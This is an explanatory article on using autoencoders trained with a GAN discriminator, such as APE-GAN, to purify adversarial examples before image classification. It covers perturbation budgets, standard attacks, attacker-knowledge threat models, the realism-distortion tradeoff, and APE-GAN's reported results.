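# Autoencoders trained with a GAN discriminator as a defence against adversarial examples

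## Autoencoders, discriminators and perturbed inputs

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Researchers have put autoencoders in front of image classifiers as a defence against adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier output a wrong label. The autoencoder should turn the altered image into a clean version. Some of these defences also train a second network, the discriminator, to tell real images from the autoencoder's outputs, while the autoencoder learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as real. Two networks trained against each other in this way form a generative adversarial network (GAN).

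Learned classifiers were vulnerable to altered inputs before modern deep learning. For example, spammers add characters to their messages to get past learned filters. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first small perturbations that reliably misled deep image classifiers.

### Perturbations and their budgets

An image classifier $F$ receives an image as a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and outputs a score for every class. Its label is the class with the highest score. Suppose it gives $x$ the correct label $y$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example as an input $x'$ for which

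$$\arg\max_k F(x')_k \neq y,\qquad \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon,\qquad x'\in[0,1]^n .$$

The first condition requires $x'$ to receive a wrong label (any wrong label in an untargeted attack, a chosen one in a targeted attack). The middle condition limits the size of the perturbation to a budget $\epsilon$. The last ensures that $x'$ is a valid image.

The norm used to measure the perturbation $\delta = x'-x$ determines which changes the budget allows. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between $x$ and $x'$, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$.

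On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255. Digital images store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each of an image's 3,072 numbers by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Some papers write the same budget as 0.031 or 8.

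Croce and Hein's L2 budget for the same images is 0.5. An attacker could spread this evenly, changing each number by about 2.3 grey levels, or use it all on one number and change that by about 127 levels. A perturbation that changes every number by the full eight levels has an L2 length of about 1.74, far over the L2 budget. Neither set of allowed images contains the other, so a robustness figure for one norm does not apply to the other.

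The L-infinity budget can be much larger for MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. It is usually 0.3, because the pixels are nearly all black or white and a reader can still make out the digit. But Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. The norms are meant to approximate what a person would notice, though Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of them does so perfectly.

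Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why a change as small as eight grey levels can matter. A linear model computes $w^\top x$ from an input $x$ and weights $w$. If the attacker sets $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, every small change pushes the output in the same direction, and the total shift is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with the size of the image, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

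### Four standard attacks

An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can compute the gradient of its loss $L$ (a measure of classification error) with respect to the image. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of the full budget in that direction:

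$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters. With $\epsilon=0.25$ on MNIST, this single step gave one of their networks an error rate of 89.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times at a smaller size $\alpha$, and after each step moves the image back inside the budget if it has strayed out:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

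Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 from a random starting point, with steps of two grey levels and a perturbation limit of eight. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes FGSM as PGD run for one step.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. Instead of fixing a budget and raising the error, it looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class $t$, by minimising

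$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x+\delta)_i-Z(x+\delta)_t,\;-\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z$ is the list of raw class scores, $\kappa$ sets the margin by which class $t$ must lead, and a binary search finds the constant $c$. Because the distance has no upper limit, the attack succeeds on almost every image for an ordinary network, so the informative result is the average distance it needed.

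Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, to work without manual tuning. It runs two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, FAB, which searches for a minimal perturbation, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Combining different attacks in AutoAttack exposes weaknesses that a single attack can miss. One published CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 89.5% under the first PGD variant, 35.8% under Square Attack and zero under the second PGD variant, which differs from the first mainly in its loss function. Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 deterministic models from recent papers were less robust than originally reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench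 listed AutoAttack scores for more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### Autoencoders and GANs

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder $e$ maps an input $x$ to a code $e(x)$, and the decoder $h$ maps the code back to something of the input's size. Training minimises a reconstruction loss, usually the mean squared error, which is proportional to

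$$\|h(e(x))-x\|_2^2 .$$

The code typically has fewer dimensions than the input. The encoder must therefore discard extraneous information and keep what matters most for rebuilding the input (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021, *Generative Models for Security*). When an autoencoder is used as a defence, the hope is that the encoder also discards the perturbation.

A denoising autoencoder is explicitly trained to remove noise. It receives a training image with noise added and learns to reproduce the clean image, so the loss becomes $\|h(e(x+\text{noise}))-x\|_2^2$. But random noise is a poor model of an attack, because the effects of its changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a classifier trained on images with random noise of size $\epsilon$ still got 86.2% of FGSM images wrong, while training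 on FGSM images cut the error of a similar classifier from 89.4% to 17.9%. Their experiment didn't include an autoencoder, but the argument about cancelling noise applies equally to one, and it is a reason to train a denoiser on attacked images.

A GAN, which Goodfellow and others proposed in 2014, pairs a generator $G$ with a discriminator $D$. In the original design the generator turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and the discriminator outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that an image is real. They train on a single objective with opposite signs:

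$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The first average is over real images and the second is over random inputs. The discriminator's updates increase the sum by pushing $D(x)$ towards 1 on real images and $D(G(z))$ towards 0 on generated ones. The generator can affect only the second term, and its updates decrease that term by making $D(G(z))$ larger. Unlike a reconstruction loss, the objective has no term that compares an output with a particular original.

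Bauer and Bindschaedler describe two common failures in GAN training. If one network learns much faster than the other, the gradients vanish and learning stops. Even when the two networks are balanced, training can end in mode collapse, where the generator keeps producing a few high-scoring outputs instead of matching the variety in the data.

### The defended pipeline

A purifier is a network that processes an input to remove perturbations before the classifier receives it. With a purifier $G$ in place, the system looks like this:

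```
input x'  ->  purifier G  ->  reconstruction G(x')  ->  classifier F  ->  label
```

The defended system is the composition $F(G(x'))$. Its designers usually assume that natural images lie in a small part of the space of all possible inputs, called the data manifold. They describe a perturbation as moving an image off the manifold, and the purifier as meant to move it back. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes two early systems in these terms. MagNet uses plain autoencoders and detectors that reject inputs too far from the manifold. APE-GAN trains its purifier against a discriminator, and the purifier takes an attacked image as input instead of the random numbers a standard generator takes.

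The diagram omits the discriminator because the defender needs it only to train the purifier $G$ and can discard it afterwards. The discriminator can therefore affect robustness only by changing how $G$ behaves.

### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

Training against a discriminator and training on attacked inputs both go by the name "adversarial training", and a defence can use both at once. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, but their way of computing the examples was too expensive for the method to be practical. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical with FGSM, which is cheap enough to produce fresh attacked images throughout training, and remarked that the procedure could be read as "learning to play an adversarial game". Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that is now standard:

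$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

For each training image, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the classifier's error, in practice by running PGD. The outer minimisation then adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the error on that perturbed image.

Mądry's formula resembles the GAN objective in that both are a minimum over a maximum, but the two adversaries have little in common. A discriminator is a network that keeps its weights from one image to the next, and its output indicates whether an image looks real. The adversary in Mądry's formula is a new perturbation $\delta$ for each image, held to a fixed budget and chosen to raise the classification error. Training a purifier against a discriminator therefore need not include any attacked images. From here on,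 adversarial training means only training on inputs perturbed to maximize the classification error.

"Adversarial loss" has the same problem. Mądry and colleagues use it for the value of the inner maximisation, the classifier's error under the worst perturbation the attack could find. In writing on GANs it usually means the generator's penalty for outputs that the discriminator recognises as fake. The two can move in opposite directions: a purifier that turns an attacked image of a cat into a flawless picture of a dog has a low adversarial loss in the GAN sense and a high one in Mądry's. (An "adversarial autoencoder", to add to the confusion, is a generative model that uses a GAN to shape its codes, and has nothing to do with attacks.)

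Separate names remove the ambiguity. A purifier's training loss can have up to three parts:

$$\underbrace{\|G(x')-x\|_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction loss}}\;+\;\lambda_1\underbrace{\log\big(1-D(G(x'))\big)}_{\text{GAN loss}}\;+\;\lambda_2\underbrace{L\big(F(G(x')),y\big)}_{\text{attack-classification loss}}$$

The GAN loss rewards outputs that the discriminator classifies as real. The attack-classification loss is the classifier's error on attacked inputs after reconstruction. It matters in AToP, a later method that trains the purifier on attacks against the whole system. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the losses, and either can be zero. Setting $\lambda_1$ to zero and retraining with everything else unchanged would show what the discriminator adds.

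### What the attacker knows

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size. It is an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest possible attack of that size, because a better attack may cause errors on inputs that the first one did not. For a system with two networks, the figure depends most on which of them the attacker took into account.

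Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. They studied detectors, which reject attacked inputs, but the same levels apply to purifiers, which clean them.

A zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier $F$ but does not know that a defence exists. The attacker searches for a $\delta$ that raises $L(F(x+\delta),y)$ without accounting for the purifier $G$, which makes this a static attack. A perfect-knowledge attacker has every parameter of both networks and can mount an adaptive attack by searching for a $\delta$ that raises $L(F(G(x+\delta)),y)$. The purifier is an ordinary neural network, so the attacker can usually compute gradients through it.

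A limited-knowledge attacker, the intermediate case, knows what kind of defence is in place and how its designers trained it, but doesn't have its parameters. This attacker relies on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples for one network to work on another that does the same task. The attacker trains a private copy of the defence, attacks the copy, and submits the resulting adversarial examples to the original.

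Carlini and Wagner treat resistance to the zero-knowledge attacker as a minimum requirement. One of their cases shows that a defence can do well on this test and still give little protection against an attacker who targets the defended network. Grosse and colleagues had trained an MNIST classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples, and it detected 98.5% of Carlini-Wagner attacks computed on the undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%.

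Purifiers also protect much less against attackers who know of them. Meng and Chen reported in *MagNet* (2017) that their autoencoders kept accuracy on MNIST above 99% against the Carlini-Wagner attack when the attacker targeted the classifier without the defence. Carlini and Wagner found that an attacker who knew of the defence and trained copies of it succeeded 99% of the time, with somewhat larger perturbations.

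Knowledge matters even for a single network with no purifier. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on worst-case inputs, then attacked it with the same budget of eight grey levels from several starting points:

| Network on which the attack was computed | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none (clean images) | none | 87.3% |
| copy with ordinary training | PGD, 7 steps | 86.0% |
| independent copy with the same robust training | PGD, 7 steps | 64.2% |
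| the network itself | FGSM | 56.1% |
| the network itself | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| the network itself | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The first attack in the table lowers the classifier's accuracy by barely a percentage point. A paper that reported only that row could claim 86% robust accuracy for a network whose accuracy falls below 46% against a better-informed attacker. A robust accuracy figure is therefore meaningless unless the paper also states the norm, the budget, the attack and what the attacker knew.

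The usual labels do not settle the last of these, because papers use them differently. An attacker who has the classifier but is unaware of the defence is "grey-box" in *Gradient Similarity* (2018), a paper on detecting attacks, and "black-box" in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018). The MagNet paper reserves "gray-box" for an attacker who does know of the defence. Li and colleagues observe that what a grey-box attacker can see varies with the problem, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, still complained of "hard-to-compare threat models" after nearly a decade of research. "Static" and "adaptive" avoid this confusion because they distinguish an attacker who optimised against $F$ alone from one who optimised against $F$ with $G$ in front of it.

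## What the discriminator is meant to add

An autoencoder trained on reconstruction loss alone tends to produce blurred images, and a discriminator penalises blur. In *APE-GAN*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) also wanted the discriminator to make the purifier's outputs lie on the manifold of clean images.

### Why squared error produces blur

Suppose a purifier has to restore a pixel whose original value was either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and nothing in the input indicates which. If it outputs $a$, its average squared error is

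$$\tfrac12 a^2+\tfrac12(1-a)^2=\big(a-\tfrac12\big)^2+\tfrac14 .$$

A network trained on squared error therefore learns to output 0.5, a grey that the original never had, because this gives an average squared error of 0.25. An output of 0 or 1 is exactly right half the time and wrong by the full range otherwise, which gives an average of 0.5.

For whole images too, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible originals, weighted by their probability. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) made this argument about predicting the next frame of a video in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*. If an object may move left or right, the network outputs a blend of both futures, which matches neither. Switching to absolute error does not solve the problem. In the pixel example, every output between 0 and 1 then has the same expected error, 0.5,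 so grey is penalised no more than black or white. In *Context Encoders*, Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) trained networks to fill in missing regions of photographs and found no significant difference between the two losses.

A denoiser that avoids averaging can still produce an unrealistic set of outputs. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) compared two ideal denoisers on noisy MNIST digits and blank images, with one blank for every ten digits. The denoiser that minimised squared error produced blurred digits. The other returned the most probable original, so each of its outputs was a sharp, valid image. But as the noise increased, more of its outputs were blank, because the blank was the only image that occurred thousands of times in the data.

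A purifier has less ambiguity to resolve than these networks do. With a budget of 8/255, the original must lie within eight grey levels of the attacked image at every pixel, so two candidate originals can differ by at most sixteen. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so the two can still be told apart. Blur more likely comes from the autoencoder's code. The decoder receives only the code, so the output that minimises squared error is the average of all originals that share it. A narrower code may discard more of the perturbation, but more originals then share each code and are averaged together.

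### The tradeoff between realism and distortion

Blau and Michaeli measured a restoration method in two ways. Its distortion is the average difference between each output and its own original. Its realism depends on the distance between two distributions, that of its outputs and that of real images, with no pairing of outputs and originals. They connect this distance to the best possible discriminator. Given an image that is equally likely to be real or restored, such a discriminator identifies it correctly with probability

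$$p_{\text{success}}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d_{TV}(p_X,p_{\hat X}),$$

where $p_X$ is the distribution of real images, $p_{\hat X}$ that of the outputs, and $d_{TV}$ the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

They proved that a limit exists whenever the input does not fully determine the original. At the limit, a method can reduce distortion only by making its output less realistic, and vice versa. This holds for every distortion measure, including those designed to match human judgement. For squared error, they also proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error. A method can achieve this by choosing its output at random from the possible originals, in proportion to their probability.

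The pixel example reaches that bound exactly, since 0.5 is twice 0.25. Freirich and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the whole curve for squared error. As *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates their result, the lowest possible error at a distance $P$ from the real distribution is

$$D(P)=D^*+\big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2 .$$

$D^*$ is the minimum error, and $P^*$ is the averaging method's Wasserstein-2 distance. This distance is roughly how far the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. For the pixel, $D^*=0.25$ and $P^*=0.5$, which gives the first three rows below.

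| Output for the ambiguous pixel | Average squared error | Distance from real pixels |
|---|---|---|
| always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 or 0.75, at random | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 1, at random | 0.5 | 0 |
| always 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Closing the first half of the gap in realism adds only 0.0625 to the error, while closing the second half adds 0.1875. A sharp output can still be unrealistic. The purifier in the last row always outputs 0, so it never produces the white pixels that make up half of the real data, and it is further from the real distribution than a purifier that outputs grey.

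Blau and Michaeli found the same pattern among 16 published methods for enlarging images. None combined very low distortion with very high realism. The most realistic had nearly $\sqrt2$ times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate, or nearly twice the squared error, and the theory allows a factor of two.

### The combined loss

Without the attack-classification loss, a purifier trained with a discriminator minimises the reconstruction loss plus $\lambda_1$ times the GAN loss. Shen and colleagues trained APE-GAN with a similar weighted sum, using FGSM images as inputs.

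The reconstruction loss compares each output with its own original and pulls it towards the average of the plausible originals, while the GAN loss pulls it towards whatever the discriminator scores as real. In the pixel example, the discriminator learns that real pixels are never 0.5, so grey gets a low score and the gradient moves the output towards black or white. Either one gets a high score. If the input contains some evidence about the original, only the reconstruction loss trains the purifier to use it.

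Mathieu and colleagues point out that with the GAN loss alone, the generator can always find outputs that fool the discriminator without being close to the target. The discriminator then learns to reject those outputs, the generator shifts to others, and training can become unstable. They kept the reconstruction loss at full weight and gave the GAN loss a weight of 0.05.

The weight $\lambda_1$ selects a point on the tradeoff curve, because the GAN loss approximates a distance between the two distributions. Blau and Michaeli trained digit denoisers with different weights, and the outputs went gradually from blurred and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. One of these denoisers matched the error of the denoiser that returns the most probable original, and its outputs were far more realistic.

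A network still some way from the limit can improve on both measures at once. Mathieu and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a logarithmic score that rises as squared error falls) of 27.6 decibels for a network trained on squared error alone and 30.6 for one trained with a discriminator as well. They also fine-tuned the second network on larger image patches, so the discriminator may not account for all of the gain.

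Recent purifiers still use a discriminator to reduce blur. In *RemedyGS*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend a system that builds 3D scenes from photographs against images altered to use up its memory and computing time. Their purifier, trained on squared error, left some regions too smooth, so they added a discriminator. On the three scenes in their ablation, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio of the finished 3D scenes by between 0.1 and 0.5 decibels, roughly 3 to 10% less squared error. Adding extra connections from the purifier's encoder to its decoder had earlier raised the ratio by up to 2.9 decibels. The discriminator may not account for all of the later gain, because the final loss also adds a perceptual distance to the squared error. The ablation measures image quality, and the system has no classifier, so the results give no information about robust accuracy.

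### Where the discriminator sits

In APE-GAN, the discriminator receives the purifier's output image. Other designs give it the autoencoder's latent code, or the input and output together. These choices lead to different guarantees.

The discriminator can be applied to the autoencoder's output image. An early example is the VAE-GAN of Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*. It starts from a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes and whose loss keeps those codes close to a standard normal distribution. The decoder is also the generator of a GAN. Larsen and colleagues also used the discriminator to replace the pixel-by-pixel reconstruction loss, measuring the distance between the activations that the original and the reconstruction produce in one of its hidden layers. They did this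 because moving a picture slightly sideways causes a large squared error, even though a person would hardly notice the shift.

The VAE-GAN produced sharper faces than an ordinary variational autoencoder, but its pixel-level likelihood on CIFAR-10 was far worse. A variant that used the hidden-layer distance without the GAN loss sometimes added noisy blue patterns to its reconstructions. Larsen and colleagues suspected that the distance could fall to zero for such patterns, so the loss would not penalise them. They also got better results when they did not train the encoder on the GAN loss. In a purifier built this way, the GAN loss would not train the encoder to discard the perturbation.

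A discriminator on the output can push the outputs as a group to resemble real images, but it cannot ensure that any one output matches its original. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), the CycleGAN paper, explains that a network with enough capacity can map its inputs to any permutation of the target images and still produce the right distribution. Suppose a purifier turned every attacked 3 into a natural-looking 8 and every attacked 8 into a natural-looking 3. If the two digits were equally common, its GAN loss could be as low as that of a perfect purifier.

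*Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2015) applies the discriminator to the encoder's codes rather than to images. The discriminator learns to distinguish these codes from random samples of a distribution that the designer chooses, such as a Gaussian, and the encoder learns to produce codes that the discriminator classifies as samples. Each training step first updates the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction loss, then updates the discriminator, then updates the encoder to make its codes harder to distinguish from the samples.

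This shapes the codes of the training set taken together:

$$q(z)=\int q(z\mid x)\,p_d(x)\,dx ,$$

where $p_d$ is the distribution of the data and $q(z\mid x)$ that of the codes for a single image $x$. When $q(z)$ matches the chosen distribution, the codes leave no empty regions, and the decoder should turn any code from that distribution into a sensible image. Nothing in this objective keeps the code of an attacked image near the code of its original. In the two-dimensional codes that Makhzani and colleagues plotted for MNIST, different digits lie side by side with sharp transitions between them, so a code that moves a short way across a border decodes to another digit. The quality of the images depends on the reconstruction loss, blur included. *Denoising Adversarial Autoencoders* (2017) adds a denoising criterion to this design, which gives the encoder a reason to ignore random noise,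 though not perturbations chosen to mislead a classifier.

Makhzani and colleagues also gave the discriminator class labels during training, so that each digit occupied its own part of the code space. This links codes to classes for the labelled training images, but an attacker could still look for a perturbation that moves an image's code from one digit's part to another's.

Mathieu and colleagues gave their discriminator the earlier frames of a video along with the predicted ones, so a predicted frame had to look real and also follow from the frames before it. A purifier's discriminator could likewise judge input-output pairs. A real pair would be an attacked image with its true original, $(x',x)$, and a fake pair would be $(x',G(x'))$. The purifier that swaps 3s and 8s would fail this test because the training data never pairs an attacked 3 with a clean 8.

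*The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024) describes the ideal result of training on pairs alone as a network that draws at random from the possible originals of each input. This is a stronger target than realism, which a network can reach while ignoring its input. But most purifiers give one fixed output for each input, and Ohayon and colleagues prove that such a network must become more sensitive to small input changes as it approaches the ideal.

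Giving the discriminator pairs can also make training harder. Pathak and colleagues found that a discriminator given the surrounding picture could recognise a filled-in region by the visible seam at its edge, so they did not give it the surrounding picture. A discriminator trained on pairs also learns only from the attacks in its training set.

### Four premises

For a purifier trained with a discriminator to make a classifier robust, four things need to be true:

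1. Perturbations push inputs off the data manifold.
2. The discriminator keeps the purifier's outputs on the manifold.
3. Each output keeps the class of its original.
4. An attacker who knows about the purifier cannot steer the reconstruction towards a wrong class.

The GAN loss addresses the second premise by lowering the score of outputs that differ visibly or statistically from real images. The experiments on blur are evidence that it does this in practice.

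Whether a perturbation moves an image off the data manifold depends on the data and the attack, not on the purifier's loss. If the discriminator already classifies an attacked image as natural, the GAN loss does not train the purifier to alter it. Depending on the manifold's geometry, an attacker may be able to reach another class without leaving the manifold.

The reconstruction loss is mostly what preserves the image's class, but it does so indirectly. Squared error is summed over all pixels, and the few that separate a 3 from an 8 contribute little to the total. The GAN loss can even make the class harder to preserve. Where the evidence for a stroke is weak, squared error leads the purifier to draw it faintly, and the classifier can still use that faintness. The GAN loss favours drawing the stroke fully or not at all, which discards this information. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On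 The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, proved that a restoration method cannot in general minimise distortion, lack of realism and classification error together, whether the classifier is fixed in advance or is the best possible one for the restored images. As an extreme example, a purifier that ignores its input and returns a random real image has perfect realism, but with ten equally common classes it keeps the right class only 10% of the time.

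No term in the combined loss corresponds to the fourth premise, and neither part involves searching for inputs that make $F(G(x'))$ wrong. Shen and colleagues instead appeal to GAN theory, in which the generator's outputs have the same distribution as the data at the optimum. They argue that this coincides with the aim of removing the perturbation.

That optimum comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They showed that against the best possible discriminator the objective takes the value

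$$C(G)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_G\big),$$

where $p_G$ is the distribution of the generator's outputs and JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. The minimum therefore requires $p_G=p_{\text{data}}$. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, which real ones are not. More importantly for a defence, it concerns the distribution of outputs as a whole, averaged over the inputs used in training.

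The GAN loss is an average, so it can be close to its optimum even when the purifier fails on the rare inputs an attacker is looking for. If a purifier's outputs follow the real distribution except on one input in a thousand, where it produces garbage, the total variation distance between its outputs and real data is at most 0.001. By Blau and Michaeli's formula, the best possible discriminator would then be right at most 50.05% of the time. An attacker who could move any image into that faulty region would still defeat the defence every time.

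The training inputs cause a further problem. In APE-GAN, $p_G$ describes the purifier's outputs on FGSM images, but an adaptive attacker searches for new inputs, which need not resemble those images. So even the second premise, which the GAN loss does address, holds only on average and only for the kind of attack used in training. Robustness requires the correct label for every perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, which is why Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training maximises the loss over $\delta$ for each image before averaging. The combined loss instead averages over perturbations that the designer chose beforehand.

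## Published defences and the results their authors reported

Shen and colleagues reported that placing APE-GAN in front of an MNIST classifier cut its error rate under FGSM from 96.3% to 2.8%. The papers on two later defences that use a discriminator, AutoGAN and the Neural Representation Purifier, also report large gains. Most of the tests used static attacks. None of the three papers includes results for the same purifier trained without the GAN loss, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the discriminator.

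### How APE-GAN works

Shen and colleagues built their purifier from convolutional layers, which compute each output number from a small patch of the input. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, two such layers each halve the height and width of the image, and two deconvolutional layers then restore the original size. After the second layer, a 28 by 28 digit becomes a 7 by 7 grid with 128 numbers at every position. This code has 6,272 numbers, eight times as many as the 784 pixels in the input. Because it has room for the whole image, including the perturbation, the network learns to remove perturbations only because its training targets are clean.

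The wide code also weakens the usual argument for a discriminator, which is that it reduces blur. The most likely cause of blur is a code so narrow that many original images share it. Shen and colleagues note that down-sampling can lose detail, but they report no measure of image quality, with or without the GAN loss.

Each training pair consisted of a clean image and its FGSM version. The perturbation size was 0.1 on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 value is about 25/255, three times the usual size. The MNIST purifier trained for two passes through the full training set, and the CIFAR-10 purifier for ten. The ImageNet purifier trained for thirty passes through 50,000 images chosen at random from the more than one million in the dataset.

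The loss is 0.7 times the mean squared error plus 0.3 times the GAN loss. The two terms have different scales, so the larger weight on the reconstruction loss does not necessarily make it dominate. An MNIST digit perturbed by 0.3 has a mean squared error of at most 0.09, so if a purifier returned it unchanged, the reconstruction term would be at most $0.7\times0.09=0.063$. If the discriminator gave the same output a 50% chance of being real, the GAN term would be $0.3\times(-\log 0.5)\approx0.21$, more than three times as much. Even this comparison does not settle which term has more influence, because training follows the terms' gradients rather than their values.

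Each training step updates the purifier twice and the discriminator once. Shen and colleagues chose this ratio because the discriminator often learns much faster than the purifier, and they wanted to keep the discriminator's loss from falling to zero.

The discriminator's loss contains an error as printed. The standard form, and the one in the paper, are

$$\ell_D^{\text{standard}}=-\sum\big[\log D(x)+\log\big(1-D(G(x'))\big)\big],$$

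$$\ell_D^{\text{printed}}=-\sum\big[\log D(x)+\log D(G(x'))\big].$$

A discriminator can minimise the discriminator loss as printed by outputting 1 for every image, real or purified, without telling them apart. This is probably a misprint, because the text describes a discriminator that learns to separate clean images from reconstructed ones. The paper's min-max objective has a minus sign in front of the last term, which pushes the discriminator in the right direction. But it also lacks the "$1-$" inside the logarithm, so the discriminator could increase the objective without limit. The purifier's own GAN loss, $\sum[1-\log D(G(x'))]$, is sound, because the constant 1 doesn't affect the gradient and $-\log D(G(x'))$ is a common substitute for $\log(1-D(G(x')))$.

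A discriminator trained on the loss exactly as printed would learn to score everything as real. The GAN loss would then give the purifier almost no gradient, so the purifier would in effect train on squared error alone. This would serve as the control experiment that the paper lacks.

### APE-GAN's results

Shen and colleagues tested seven attacks: FGSM, L-BFGS, DeepFool, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), and the L2, L-infinity and L0 versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The L0 distance counts how many numbers in the image have changed, regardless of the size of the changes. JSMA is also designed to change few pixels, and selects those that most affect the output. DeepFool and L-BFGS both search for a small L2 perturbation. The table gives the classifier's error rate in percent on the attacked images, first without APE-GAN and then with it.

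| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.9 → 40.1 | 77.8 → 26.4 | 96.3 → 2.8 |
| L-BFGS | 93.3 → 42.9 | 92.7 → 19.9 | 93.4 → 2.2 |
| DeepFool | 98.4 → 45.9 | 98.3 → 19.2 | 97.1 → 2.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 99.7 → 26.1 | 100.0 → 30.5 | 100.0 → 1.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 100.0 → 27.0 | 100.0 → 32.2 | 100.0 → 1.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 100.0 → 29.4 | 100.0 → 46.9 | 100.0 → 27.0 |
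| JSMA | 98.7 → 45.0 | 94.1 → 38.3 | 97.8 → 38.6 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because Shen and colleagues used different classifiers for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the classifier in the Carlini-Wagner tests misclassified 20.2% of clean images, while the one in the FGSM test misclassified 9.9%. After purification, the error rate was therefore about 10 percentage points above the clean-image rate for the L2 attack and about 16 points above it for FGSM, although the table shows a higher error for the L2 attack.

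Purification slightly raised the error on clean images, from 0.8% to 1.2% on MNIST, from 9.9% to 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.9% to 24.0% on ImageNet. On images with random Gaussian noise, it lowered the error on all three datasets, by between 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points.

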